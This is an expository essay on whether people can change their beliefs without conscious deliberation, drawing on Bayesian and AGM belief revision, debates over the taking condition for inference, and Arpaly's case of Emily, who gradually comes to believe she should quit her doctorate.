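# Changing one's mind without conscious reasoning: whether belief updating can be separated from deliberation

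## What it means to change a belief, and what about it can be unconscious

Belief updating is any change in what someone believes, or in how strongly, that responds to information. Some of it is easy to observe, as when a juror weighs the testimony and arrives at a view. Much of it seems to happen without such deliberation. A commuter who moves to a new town in spring may at first think her bus is punctual. By autumn she leaves the house ten minutes early and, if a colleague asks, says the bus is often late. She never stopped to consider the matter and make up her mind, but her view changed sensibly in response to the late buses.

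Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how often people change their minds without conscious reasoning, and about what happens when they do. They disagree partly because "belief" and "conscious" each have more than one meaning. Whether beliefs can be updated without explicit reasoning matters to anyone who models learning, in people or in artificial agents, because a model in which every change of belief requires stated reasons differs a good deal from one in which reasons are optional.

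### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. This needs no active reflection, since adults believe far more than they could have in mind at any one time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). The entry gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. Philosophers call his belief occurrent when it crosses his mind and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. A change of mind is mainly a change in standing belief, the lasting state that guides inference and action whether or not the person is thinking about it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, also write that someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. So the commuter's early departures are evidence of what she believes, as much as her answer to the colleague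 is.

Beliefs also come in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). These degrees are often explained in terms of bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Updating therefore includes slow changes in confidence that never reverse a belief, and these are presumably the easiest to miss.

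To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of treating it as true for some purpose. Acceptance is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular practical situation. A scientist may accept a theory, stop asking whether it is true and build her research on it, while doubting that it is literally correct. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Michael Bratman, a man believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until he has checked, because a fall would be so dangerous. Accepting a claim involves deciding to treat the question as closed, so anyone who confuses acceptance with belief will see a decision behind every change of belief.

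### Explicit reasoning, and two senses of "conscious"

Explicit reasoning is stepwise thought in which the thinker is aware of the considerations and can report them. Deliberation is explicit reasoning done to settle a question about what to think or do. Inference is broader. It is a transition from some beliefs to another that depends on their contents, and philosophers disagree about whether it has to be conscious. Some accept a "taking condition", on which a person infers only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason.

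Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that the word "conscious" mixes up two concepts. One is felt experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. The other is access, which a state has if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states, but he thought reportability was often the best practical guide to them.

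Block's example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. In his description, she experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. He also discussed blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people with a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Some of these patients can still reliably "guess" whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise, so influence on behaviour is not enough for access.

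The puzzle about the commuter concerns access, meaning what she can report and reason from, regardless of what it felt like to stand at the stop. A belief is unconscious in this sense only if she could not call it up and report it even when the question arose. Thinking about something else does not make a belief unconscious. Harry, for example, can give his opinion of plaid ties as soon as anyone asks.

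### What the formal theories fix, and what they leave open

The standard theories of rational belief change are mathematical, and they have remarkably little to do with awareness. The best known is Bayes' rule, which Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, describe as the normative model for updating a hypothesis on new evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

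P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the degree of belief in H before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Their example is someone who finds the ground wet and wonders whether it rained in the night. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she gave rain a probability of 0.3 beforehand, and that the ground is wet on 90% of mornings after a rainy night and 20% of mornings after a dry one. Her new degree of belief should be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

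The other standard account deals with full beliefs. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set it out in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*, and it is known by their initials, AGM. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough other sentences to keep the set consistent. Revision is usually defined as contraction by the negation of p, followed by expansion by p.

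The two main principles are Success and minimal change. Success requires the new sentence to be among the person's beliefs after the revision (p ∈ K * p). Minimal change requires a person to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Suppose the commuter believes that the 8:10 is a city bus and that all city buses run on Sundays, and then learns that the 8:10 does not run on Sundays. She must believe the news to satisfy Success, and she must drop at least one of the old beliefs to stay consistent. Under minimal change, she should keep every belief that the conflict doesn't affect, such as her opinion of the coffee at the station. To decide which belief to drop, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value in inquiry and giving up the lowest first.

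Logicians contest both ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that a person may reasonably find some claims so implausible that nothing could make her believe them, which counts against Success. For contraction, AGM expresses minimal change through a postulate called Recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. In the entry's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. He should believe this, but he need not believe again that she had a son and a daughter.

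These objections concern which beliefs should survive. Hardly anyone in the debate asks whether the person notices the change, because of the form of the theory. Its central function takes an old belief set and an input and assigns a new belief set, with no explicit representation of time. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, wrote that his account prescribes shifts between ideal states of belief but not the psychological details of how anyone makes them (quoted in Hill 2013, *Awareness and equilibrium*).

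Theorists chose to leave awareness out of the standard formal models of belief change, and Hill argues that the models therefore can't account for some cases. In one of these, Tom, a doctor who was once the regional specialist in an illness, believed that a certain drug had a good chance of curing it. He changes hospitals and doesn't think about the illness for two years. When a patient with the condition arrives, Tom remembers his old opinion but no longer holds it firmly enough to prescribe the drug, though he has learned nothing new about it. Either becoming aware of the question changed his belief, or the belief had lapsed earlier without anything prompting it. The standard models allow for neither. One could reply that Tom had in effect planned to let the belief expire, but Hill points out that the models don't include such plans. The formal theories therefore assume, rather than show,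 that awareness makes no difference.

### The bus, calculated twice

Still, the formal theories let us ask precisely whether a process can reach the result they require without reviewing the evidence. In at least one simple case, it can.

Let θ be the long-run share of buses that are late. The commuter does not know θ, so her belief is a probability distribution over its possible values. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and its mean is a / (a + b). She starts with Beta(2, 8), whose mean is 0.2. She is about as confident as someone who has seen ten buses, two of them late.

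She then watches ten buses, and six are late. Her starting belief is proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁷, and the probability of what she saw is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives θ⁷(1 − θ)¹¹, the shape of Beta(8, 12). The mean is now 8/20, or 0.4. Adding the six late buses to a and the four punctual ones to b gives the same result.

Now drop the record altogether. Keep only a current estimate m, which starts at 0.2, and a count n, which starts at 10. After each bus set x to 1 if it was late and 0 if it was on time, and apply

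m ← m + (x − m) / (n + 1)

before raising n by 1. If the first bus is late, m rises from 0.2 to about 0.273. If the next is on time, m falls to 0.25. After ten buses, six of them late in whatever order, m is 0.4.

The agreement is exact because the right-hand side equals (nm + x) / (n + 1). Since nm is the running total of late buses, counting the two she started with, each step adds the newest bus to the total and divides by the new count, without using the earlier buses' individual results. The two stored numbers are also enough to recover the whole distribution, because a is m × n (here 0.4 × 20 = 8) and b is the remainder. The match depends on the shrinking step. If n stayed at 10, recent buses would count for more than old ones and the order would matter.

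So an agent can arrive at the answer that Bayes' rule gives without surveying the evidence or thinking about what it supports. This shows that belief updating can in principle be separated from deliberation, but it does not establish that anything in a commuter's head works this way. The rule also does not require any particular level of awareness, since she could apply it on paper, conscious of every step.

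There are some reasons to expect people to rely on shortcuts like this. Sommer and colleagues point out that an agent who stored every belief explicitly would have to search through all of them whenever it learned something new. If someone moves a book from the left of the table to the right, every stored belief about what the book is to the left of needs correcting. Working such things out only when they are needed takes less computation. Stephens (2014) argues in *Framing the web* for the much stronger conclusion that belief revision runs entirely on specialised mechanisms below the level of belief, because a system that checked all its beliefs against one another could not finish the job. This argument rests on what is computationally feasible, so it carries less weight than observations of people changing their minds would.

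### Five things a person may be unaware of

To call a change of mind "unconscious" is not yet to make a definite claim. The commuter might be unaware of any of the following:

1. The evidence. Perhaps what moved her was something she never noticed, such as how crowded the stop had become.
2. The reason the evidence bears on the question. She may remember the late buses perfectly well without ever having connected them with the bus's reliability. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the word "dawning" for changes of mind that come without deliberation after long exposure to new evidence.
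3. The step of coming to believe. There may have been no moment of judgment to notice. On the Spinozan theory, understanding a statement already includes accepting it, so no separate act of assent would be there to find.
4. The fact of the change, or its cause. She may think that she never trusted the bus, or put her view down to a newspaper article that had nothing to do with it.
5. The resulting belief. She may sincerely deny thinking the bus unreliable and go on leaving early. Psychologists study something similar as "implicit attitudes", evaluations that they infer from indirect measures such as response times, though it is controversial whether these are beliefs.

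Evidence that one part of a belief change was unconscious is not automatically evidence that another part was. If an experiment shows that people misreport what changed their view, they may still have been aware of the evidence at the time. Sommer and colleagues describe conclusions that stay in memory after the premises have been forgotten. Someone who reasoned carefully in May but by October remembers only the conclusion will then look just like someone who never reasoned at all. Practice can have a similar effect. A resident who once had to think about whether her street was safe at night may now assume that it is without considering the question.

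### Separation in both directions

If updating and explicit reasoning are separate, each should sometimes occur without the other. The commuter is a candidate for updating without reasoning. The opposite case is a person who works through an argument, finds it sound, sincerely affirms the conclusion and then behaves much as before. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He argues that her occurrent judgment has diverged from her dispositional belief, and that her state is somewhere between believing and not believing.

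One could also hold that the person does believe in equality, and that habit or feeling gets in the way. Similarly, a passenger who has studied the accident figures may believe that the plane is safe and still be frightened. Which description fits depends largely on how much of her thinking and behaviour is affected. If she readily books flights for her children and only her own take-offs frighten her, fear is the better explanation. If she also steers her family towards the train and thinks each safe landing was lucky, then reading the figures has changed what she says about flying but left most of her beliefs about it unchanged.

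## Changing a belief for a reason without knowing the reason

If the late buses changed the commuter's mind, they may only have caused the change, as a bad mood or a blow to the head might have, or they may also have been her reason for it. If she never connected the buses she remembers with the question of whether the service is reliable, it isn't obvious that they were her reason, and some philosophers think they can't have been. On their view, someone who changes her mind for a reason must at least be able to find out what the reason was.

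### The argument that inference requires awareness

The philosopher Paul Boghossian is the main defender of this view. His argument has three premises:

1. Inferring a conclusion differs from merely having one thought cause another.
2. The difference is that someone who infers takes her premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because she does.
3. Someone who takes her premises to support a conclusion is aware of this, or can become aware of it by reflecting.

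It follows that anyone who infers something is aware, or can become aware, of why she came to believe it. The second premise is the taking condition. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) notes that Boghossian allows that an inference may be quick and automatic. So even if the argument succeeds, the commuter could have come to her view without deliberating, as long as she can trace it to the late buses when she thinks about it.

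Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies borrows a case from John Turri in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that his lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The wilted lettuce is not his reason for the belief about the Patriots, and he hasn't inferred one belief from the other.

The second premise is harder to defend. Boghossian supports it with the example of a depressive who regularly follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with "yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought brings on the second because of what it is about, so nothing has misfired, unlike in the lettuce example. Boghossian says this is still only association, because the man doesn't take his own fun to support the claim about suffering.

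Smithies has two replies. First, the man presumably already believed that the world was full of suffering, in which case the first thought only reminded him of this and he formed no new belief. Second, a taking can itself trigger an association. Suppose the man mistakenly takes his fun to show that the world is full of suffering, and this makes him believe, by some quirk of association, that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is the King of Spain, and if the same kind of quirk had instead produced the belief about suffering, he would not have inferred that either, even though he took his fun to support it. Boghossian claims only that taking is necessary for inference, and he admits that it does not settle which kinds of causing count. But one of his main grounds for thinking it necessary was the contrast between inference and association, and taking doesn't explain that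 contrast.

Boghossian's other main argument is that people praise and blame one another for reasoning well or badly, which he thinks would make no sense unless reasoning were something a person does and controls. Smithies objects that people also blame someone for disbelieving what is in plain sight, even though Boghossian doesn't apply the taking condition to beliefs based on sight. People seem able to act for a reason without being answerable for the action. A toddler can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, without representing her liking as a reason and without anyone holding her responsible.

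Smithies also describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know by inference who is home, but she presumably lacks any concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian has suggested that children acquire this concept, which they express with the word "so", at around three or four. The example isn't decisive, because she may simply associate the noise of the door with her father's arrival after often experiencing them together. A case in which association predicts the wrong answer would be better evidence.

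### The regress

The best-known objection to the taking condition goes back to Lewis Carroll. Someone believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. She concludes that the streets are wet. According to the taking condition, she must also take the first two claims to support the third. If this taking is a further belief, she has to apply it by reasoning roughly that the claims support the conclusion and are true, so the conclusion is true. But that is another inference, which needs its own taking, which she must apply in turn. She could never finish the first inference, because she would first have to finish infinitely many others.

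In *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, Wright (2013) traces an infinite regress to the combination of two ideas that are harmless separately: that all inference is a form of rule-following, and that all rule-following involves inference. He argues that assigning the steps to unconscious parts of the mind doesn't help, because a finite number of unconscious systems can't complete an infinite series of steps any more than a person can.

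Wright argues that even if the taking is not a belief, its content presents a dilemma. If the content is general ("moves of this kind are allowed"), the thinker, or some part of her, must recognise the present move as one of that kind, which is an inference. If the content is specific ("this move, from these claims to that one, is allowed"), she needs a new state for every inference she could make. Since there is no limit to the number of these inferences, she would have to derive the specific states from general ones, again by inference.

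Boghossian's own solution is that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that the conclusion follows. Unlike a belief, an intuition needs no justification, so the thinker at least need not infer that she is entitled to it. To explain how it could guide her without a further inference, he points to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention controls his stroke, and he has no time for reasoning. Smithies replies that the player does infer, but unconsciously. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with his conditional intention as two premises would.

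The regress shows that any piece of thinking must include a step that is sensible in light of what came before, but that the thinker makes without taking the earlier thoughts to support it. People do sometimes take their premises to support their conclusions, as when they check each line of a proof, but Wright sees no reason to deny that ordinary inferences can happen without this. He allows that a defender could reserve the word "inference" for the steps that include it. She would still have to grant that people also move rationally between beliefs without it, which is all the commuter example requires.

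Wright proposes that a person infers a conclusion when she accepts it for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with action, as when a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her desire and belief fully explain the trip, even if she never thought them a good reason for going. Wright acknowledges that he has no account of what it is to do something for one reason and not another. He also acknowledges that it is unclear what makes the premises a person's reasons when she habitually reasons badly, for instance from "if it rains, the bus is late" and "it isn't raining" to "the bus will be on time", since no rule of good thinking connects those premises with the conclusion.

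### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to fill the first gap with psychology. In one example, a reader is so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't consciously register her front door opening and shutting. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. Association could explain this, as with the toddler. But if the roommate usually sleeps elsewhere and the landlord opens the door more often than anyone else, association would bring the landlord to mind. The landlord is abroad this week, and she still comes to believe that her roommate is home, apparently because she has used what she knows about the landlord's trip.

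They name two differences between inference and association. Inference follows logical rules that apply whatever the thoughts are about, whereas an association can link any two thoughts that have occurred together often enough. The two also change in different ways. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she was tricked into thinking otherwise, will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But telling her that two thoughts are unrelated will not break an association between them. To break it, she must repeatedly experience one without the other, a process psychologists call extinction.

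They call a move from one thought to another a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions. Both thoughts must have parts arranged as in a sentence. The mind's architecture must contain a rule whose "if" clause fits the structure of the first thought and whose "then" clause fits the structure of the second. Nothing else must intervene to produce the move. For example, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will, other things being equal, go on to think that Bertha is a cow.

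A rule is part of the mind's architecture if the mind would always make the move unless something interfered with its workings, such as a memory lapse or a head injury. The person does not believe, consult or apply the rule. The account avoids the regress because a rule that nobody has to apply needs no second rule for applying it.

Inference then doesn't require conscious endorsement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Her mind still follows the rule, so she keeps drawing conclusions by it even though she thinks it invalid. Someone who accepts modus ponens is disposed to think "P, therefore Q", and her inferences are "rich", while the logician's are bare. Both kinds of inference can be unconscious.

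Some of the evidence comes from experiments. Reverberi and colleagues showed people a conditional sentence ("if p then q") for two and a half seconds, then "p" for a twentieth of a second, with masks before and after it so that they did not consciously see it. This made "q" easier to process. Showing "q" in the same way did not make "p" easier to process, though it should have if the effect came from an association between the two. The experiment does not settle whether an effect like this amounts to a new belief.

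Another of their cases does involve a lasting change of view. Marcus goes through degrading hazing to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than Trevor, who joined a similar one without any hazing. If Marcus had merely associated the fraternity with the hazing, he should like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suppose that he reasons unconsciously that he isn't stupid, that he would be stupid to endure this for a mediocre group, and that the group must therefore be excellent. They add that the effect disappears in people who have come to think poorly of themselves, as expected if those people no longer hold the first premise. This explanation is plausible, though other unconscious processes that protect a person's self-image might predict the same results. If it is right, Marcus has changed his mind for a reason, though a rather bad one, without knowing what it is.

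The account faces two difficulties in the commuter's case. First, she reasons inductively, from a run of late buses to a view about buses in general, and not by a rule like modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that such reasoning may work on sentence-like thoughts with probabilities attached, and they accept that their theory depends on some account of this kind being right. The second difficulty is with their test. To extinguish an association between the 8:10 and lateness, one would show her punctual buses. But those buses are also evidence that the service is reliable, so a gradual change of mind would be consistent with either explanation.

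A better test would be to tell her that the delays are over, rather than let her learn it by taking the bus. If a colleague tells her that the delays came from roadworks that ended yesterday, and she at once stops leaving early, she was relying on something like a belief about the cause of the delays. If she believes the colleague but still feels a pull to leave early that only a month of punctual buses removes, association better explains the pull. She might well show some of both patterns.

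The line between inference and association is not settled. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" either has the additional thought that whatever is red is coloured, or is merely associating. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, thinks there is a third possibility. A person might go straight from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" with no further premise, but not draw the same conclusion from "x is not a whale". This habit responds to the structure of the whole thought, so it is more than a link between the ideas of whales and mammals, even though it doesn't rely on a rule of logic. Much everyday expertise may work this way.

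### Not knowing what one is responding to

The third premise is that a person can find out by reflection what she took to support her belief. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel describes someone in a post office queue who listens to the clerk deal with another customer and thinks, "she's kind". She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions, frank manner and way of handling the parcels. But the listener couldn't name any of these as what led her to the thought, or say what connects them with kindness.

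In another of Siegel's examples, a man who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that the pizza is "yucky". Without knowing it, he is responding to the pizza's saltiness and greasy look, to someone he dislikes loving pepperoni, and to moral arguments about meat that he has recently begun to find persuasive. If the next bites were less salty, or if he learned that the person he dislikes had given up pepperoni, his opinion would soften.

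Siegel argues that both people have inferred something, because the quality of their conclusions depends on the quality of what they responded to. An enemy's tastes are a poor reason for thinking badly of a pizza, and the moral arguments may be a good one. She also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The man may know that the pizza is salty but not realise that the saltiness is affecting his verdict. Or he may not know that the thing affecting him, such as his enemy's liking for pepperoni, is in his mind at all. Someone with the first kind of ignorance, as the commuter would have, could list all the evidence and still be unable to say which item had moved her.

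A defender could say that the listener does take something to support her conclusion, but only vaguely. She might think that something about the clerk shows kindness. Siegel answers that this thought comes too late to explain her conclusion. The clerk's particular tone and manner moved her, and her vague sense of being moved by something is a result of that. The defender might instead say that she takes those very features to support the conclusion, in a way that no reflection could reveal. That is consistent, but it gives up the third premise, and it is hard to see what the hidden state adds to the fact that she responded to the features.

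Siegel herself thinks that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information. She explains this through contrasts rather than a definition. A man who has looked for his passport in three rooms and then believes it is nowhere in the house may have inferred this from the search, or the belief may simply have come to him without the search playing any part. Someone who plans Monday's lunch at a café she knows is closed on Mondays is failing to use what she knows, rather than reasoning badly from it. And a thought about the dark sky can lead to one about buying light bulbs because "dark" calls up "light", whatever the person believes about either.

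Her critics can fairly complain that this is only an account of what inference isn't. Smithies acknowledges that nobody has said which kind of causing makes a transition an inference, and that we may have to treat the notion as basic. The defenders of taking are no better off. On their definition, the thinker draws the conclusion "because" of the taking, and they haven't explained that "because" either.

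### A feeling that it follows, or some control over the step

Seeing that something follows seems to differ from just finding it in one's head. Shea gives Michael Dummett's example of a student who understands every line of a mathematical proof but at one point cannot see why the next line follows from the one before. Drilling might get him to write the right line every time, but he would still lack any sense that it followed.

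Shea suggests that the student lacks a feeling of reliability, which comes with a step in reasoning and roughly tracks how dependable that pattern of reasoning has been. Two arguments about a card illustrate the feeling. In the first, if the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom; it is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom. In the second, if the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom; it is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top. Both are valid, but most people find the first easier to follow, and it feels safer to them. People are more likely to stop and think when the feeling is weak, and they usually don't notice it when it is strong. The student can have the feeling, weak or strong, without a concept of support, so the worry about toddlers doesn't apply to Shea's proposal.

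The evidence for this is indirect. Psychologists have found that people's feelings of confidence in what they have just seen or remembered are broadly reliable and affect what they do next. In studies of reasoning, how right a first answer feels predicts how much further thought a person gives it. But as Shea points out, that feeling is about the answer, while the one he proposes is about the step. He also limits the proposal to steps between conscious thoughts and takes no position on whether a step without the feeling can be an inference. The proposal would explain why the conclusion of a proof feels earned, but it explains little about a commuter who was never conscious of taking a step.

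Other philosophers think a step must involve control to count as an inference. Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe require that the step be at least potentially under the thinker's conscious control. Montemayor (2019), in *Inferential Integrity and Attention*, requires less, allowing that an unconscious process can be an inference if the agent guides it through attention. On a view like this, the commuter's case depends on whether she was attending to the buses in a way that bore on their punctuality or just standing near them with her phone.

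Montemayor concedes that control alone is too weak a test, because cases such as jumping to conclusions pass it. A person's control over where she looks, which questions she takes up and how long she stays with them also doesn't show that she controls the step from the evidence to the belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that anyone controls this step, since it is hard to imagine holding "P" and "if P then Q" clearly in mind, undistracted, and then deciding not to conclude that Q. If they are right, requiring control over the step would exclude careful conscious reasoning as well.

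### Emily and the doctorate

These cases all happen in a moment, but Arpaly is interested in changes that take years. Her 2000 paper in *Ethics*, *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment*, introduced Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry. Arpaly describes two versions of Emily, which are easy to confuse. A 2019 blog post, *It just dawned on me that*, summarises both.

In one version, Emily never changes her mind during the programme about whether she should finish the doctorate; she thinks she should. But she is dissatisfied and unmotivated for good reasons, because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't suit her research interests. These facts contribute to her unhappiness, but she doesn't consider them when she thinks about whether to stay. One day she quits on an impulse, and she may well call this irrational, since she still believes she ought to carry on. She sees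 what had been wrong only some years later, when she is settled in another job.

Arpaly claims that quitting was more rational for this Emily than staying would have been, although it went against her considered judgment. Arpaly writes in her later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, in a passage that another blogger quotes in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), that in some cases "following her best judgment would make the agent significantly irrational", while acting against it would be only a trivial failing. Arpaly is not advising anyone to ignore their own judgment, since deciding to ignore it would only mean forming a new one.

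In the other version, Emily's judgment does change. Over three years she registers the same reasons for quitting, and again leaves them out whenever she deliberates about her future. At the end of the third year it dawns on her that she should quit. She formed this new belief without weighing the matter, and she leaves because of it.

Only this second Emily is an example of belief updating. The impulsive Emily's feelings and behaviour respond to her reasons, but her belief changes only years later, perhaps by ordinary reflection. Her case bears on a different question, whether a person's considered judgment settles what it is rational for her to do. Someone could disagree with Arpaly about that and insist that acting against one's judgment is always irrational, but still accept that the second Emily changed her mind rationally without deliberating.

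An obvious objection applies to both. If Emily did not know her reasons, it may have been a lucky coincidence that she had good ones. Arpaly replies that people often act for reasons without deliberating. A tennis player returns a serve too fast for deliberation, and we call the shot brilliant, which would be an odd thing to say of a lucky twitch. (Boghossian's tennis player was there to show that an intention can guide a stroke without inference. Arpaly needs only that it can do so without deliberation, which Smithies would also accept.)

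The tennis player example shows that reasons can operate without deliberation, but not that Emily's did. Suppose that loneliness or dark winters made her gloomy about everything, including her doctorate. She would then have come to think she should quit regardless of her talents. She changed her mind for the good reasons only if her view depended on them. In that case, moving to a project that suited her should have made her doubts fade, and moving to a sunnier city should have made less difference. A real person in her position can seldom test this, and her later explanation of why she left will not settle the question, because people also find flattering reasons for past decisions.

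Dawning is also less unconscious than its name may suggest. Emily may have been aware of each discouraging fact when it came up, and she was certainly aware of her new opinion at the end. But she was not aware of the connection between the facts and the opinion, and she never stopped to weigh the facts. It is also unclear when she changed her mind. She may have come to believe that she should quit at the end of the third year, or she may have believed it earlier and only noticed then. An earlier change would be more likely if she had stopped applying for conference grants in the second year.

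### Why deliberation can't always come first

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have argued against treating Emily's case as a second-rate example of acting or believing for a reason. Doing either can't fundamentally depend on deliberation, they argue, because deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons.

Suppose that Emily does sit down one evening to decide about her future. She does it then for a reason, perhaps a deadline for renewing her funding. She considers her lab results before her savings, and at some point she stops, and she does these things for reasons too. If doing something for a reason always required deliberating about it first, she would need to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and about that too. It would not help to require only that she would have reached the same decision had she deliberated, because that hypothetical deliberation would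 also have to proceed for reasons, and would need a further hypothetical deliberation behind it.

So there must be processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary but still allow people to think and act for reasons, and ordinary deliberation must arise from them. The regress about taking concerned what licenses a single step of inference, whereas this one concerns how a whole episode of thought is started and steered. Both lead to a similar conclusion, that explicit reasoning depends on transitions nobody has reasoned about. Neither shows how much these processes can do without deliberation. They might, for example, be able to pick the next consideration to think about but be unable to add up three years of disappointment.

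### What reflection might still be needed for

On one view, the discussion above is irrelevant. Tyler Burge, Christine Korsgaard, Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle hold that a belief is a person's own because of her rational agency, which is her capacity to step back, ask whether something is true and answer for what she thinks. Their case does not depend on how beliefs form.

Suppose Emily's belief that she should quit were merely a fact she discovered about herself, like a craving. She could predict that she would leave and wonder what caused the belief, but if a friend asked, "But should you quit?", she could only report that she seemed to think so. Something would have gone badly wrong, because the friend's question normally turns her attention to the doctorate, the lab and the job market, and her belief is her answer to it. If she finds that she has no grounds for the belief, her confidence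 ordinarily weakens. A belief that never responded in this way would be something that had happened to her, and she could hardly be blamed or given credit for it.

Stated this way, the view does not require anyone to deliberate before changing her mind, so dawning is not a counterexample. The second Emily's new belief is hers because she can now take responsibility for it, by asking whether she really should quit and standing by the answer. Burge accepts that much reasoning is not reflective. According to Smithies, Burge uses "critical reasoning" to mean assessing whether premises support a conclusion, and notes that people often make inferences without doing this.

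Hilary Kornblith is sceptical about how much reflection achieves. As Shea reports his position, reflecting on an inference is unlikely to make it more reliable, since reflective thought is prone to bias and to self-serving stories about why we believe things. Kornblith also points to animals that seem to reason but cannot reflect. He counts what they do as reasoning because it adjusts flexibly to new information and circumstances, as a mere reflex would not.

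These are good grounds for doubting that reflection acts as quality control on beliefs. They are weaker grounds for doubting the claim about ownership, because a person can answer for a belief even if they do it badly. Kornblith may also be too pessimistic. Shea cites research in which people who practised syllogisms with feedback got better at solving them and at judging their own accuracy, though practice with feedback involves much more than introspection.

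Smithies, who rejects the taking condition outright, agrees that we can't hold someone responsible for her beliefs unless she can reflect on her reasons for them. Both camps can therefore say that the commuter updated her belief in response to the buses, and that she became answerable for it when her colleague asked. They still disagree about people who look for their reason and fail to find it, like Siegel's listener in the post office. A strict version of the agency view implies that the listener's belief is not fully her own. That seems too harsh, because she can still check the belief by watching how the clerk treats the next customer.

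### Did Emily deliberate and forget?

Emily is fictional, so Arpaly can stipulate that she never deliberated about the reasons that moved her. Real people may not change their minds this way. A real Emily might have spent two minutes on the tram one evening wondering whether she was any good at chemistry, and two more in the shower a week later. By the end of the third year, she might have forgotten every such episode and sincerely said that it just dawned on her. The blog post *It just dawned on me that* tentatively suggests something similar, that the supposed cases without deliberation contain deliberation of an unfamiliar kind.

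Some of these episodes wouldn't count as deliberation. Thinking "I hate this column" during a failed purification, for example, isn't an attempt to settle a question. If all of Emily's forgotten moments were like that, she was registering reasons, as Arpaly says, but if in any of them she was asking herself whether to leave, she was deliberating.

Even then, deliberation would explain only part of the change. No two-minute episode reviewed three years of evidence, so each must have started from the confidence she had left after the earlier ones, which was slightly lower each time. Since she had forgotten those episodes, something other than her memory of them must have carried the total forward, much as the running estimate did for the late buses. She would have reasoned consciously in many small steps, but their effects would have accumulated without her reasoning about the total.

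Smithies describes a case that forgotten thoughts are less likely to explain. A woman goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up already knowing that he will. But this case is also imagined, and Boghossian would say that her background knowledge caused the intuition she woke with. She might also have worked it out in the first seconds after waking.

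To find out about real Emilys, researchers would have to follow students through their degrees and prompt them at random moments to record what they were thinking. This would be hard because the prompts could miss most brief thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is awake for 16 hours a day, thinks about quitting for two minutes once a week, and gets six prompts a day. A week has 6,720 waking minutes and 42 prompts, so an average of 42 × 2 / 6,720, or 0.0125, prompts a week would land in an episode. Over three years, the prompts would catch about two of her 156 episodes. A student could easily have thought about quitting many times even if her records never mentioned it.

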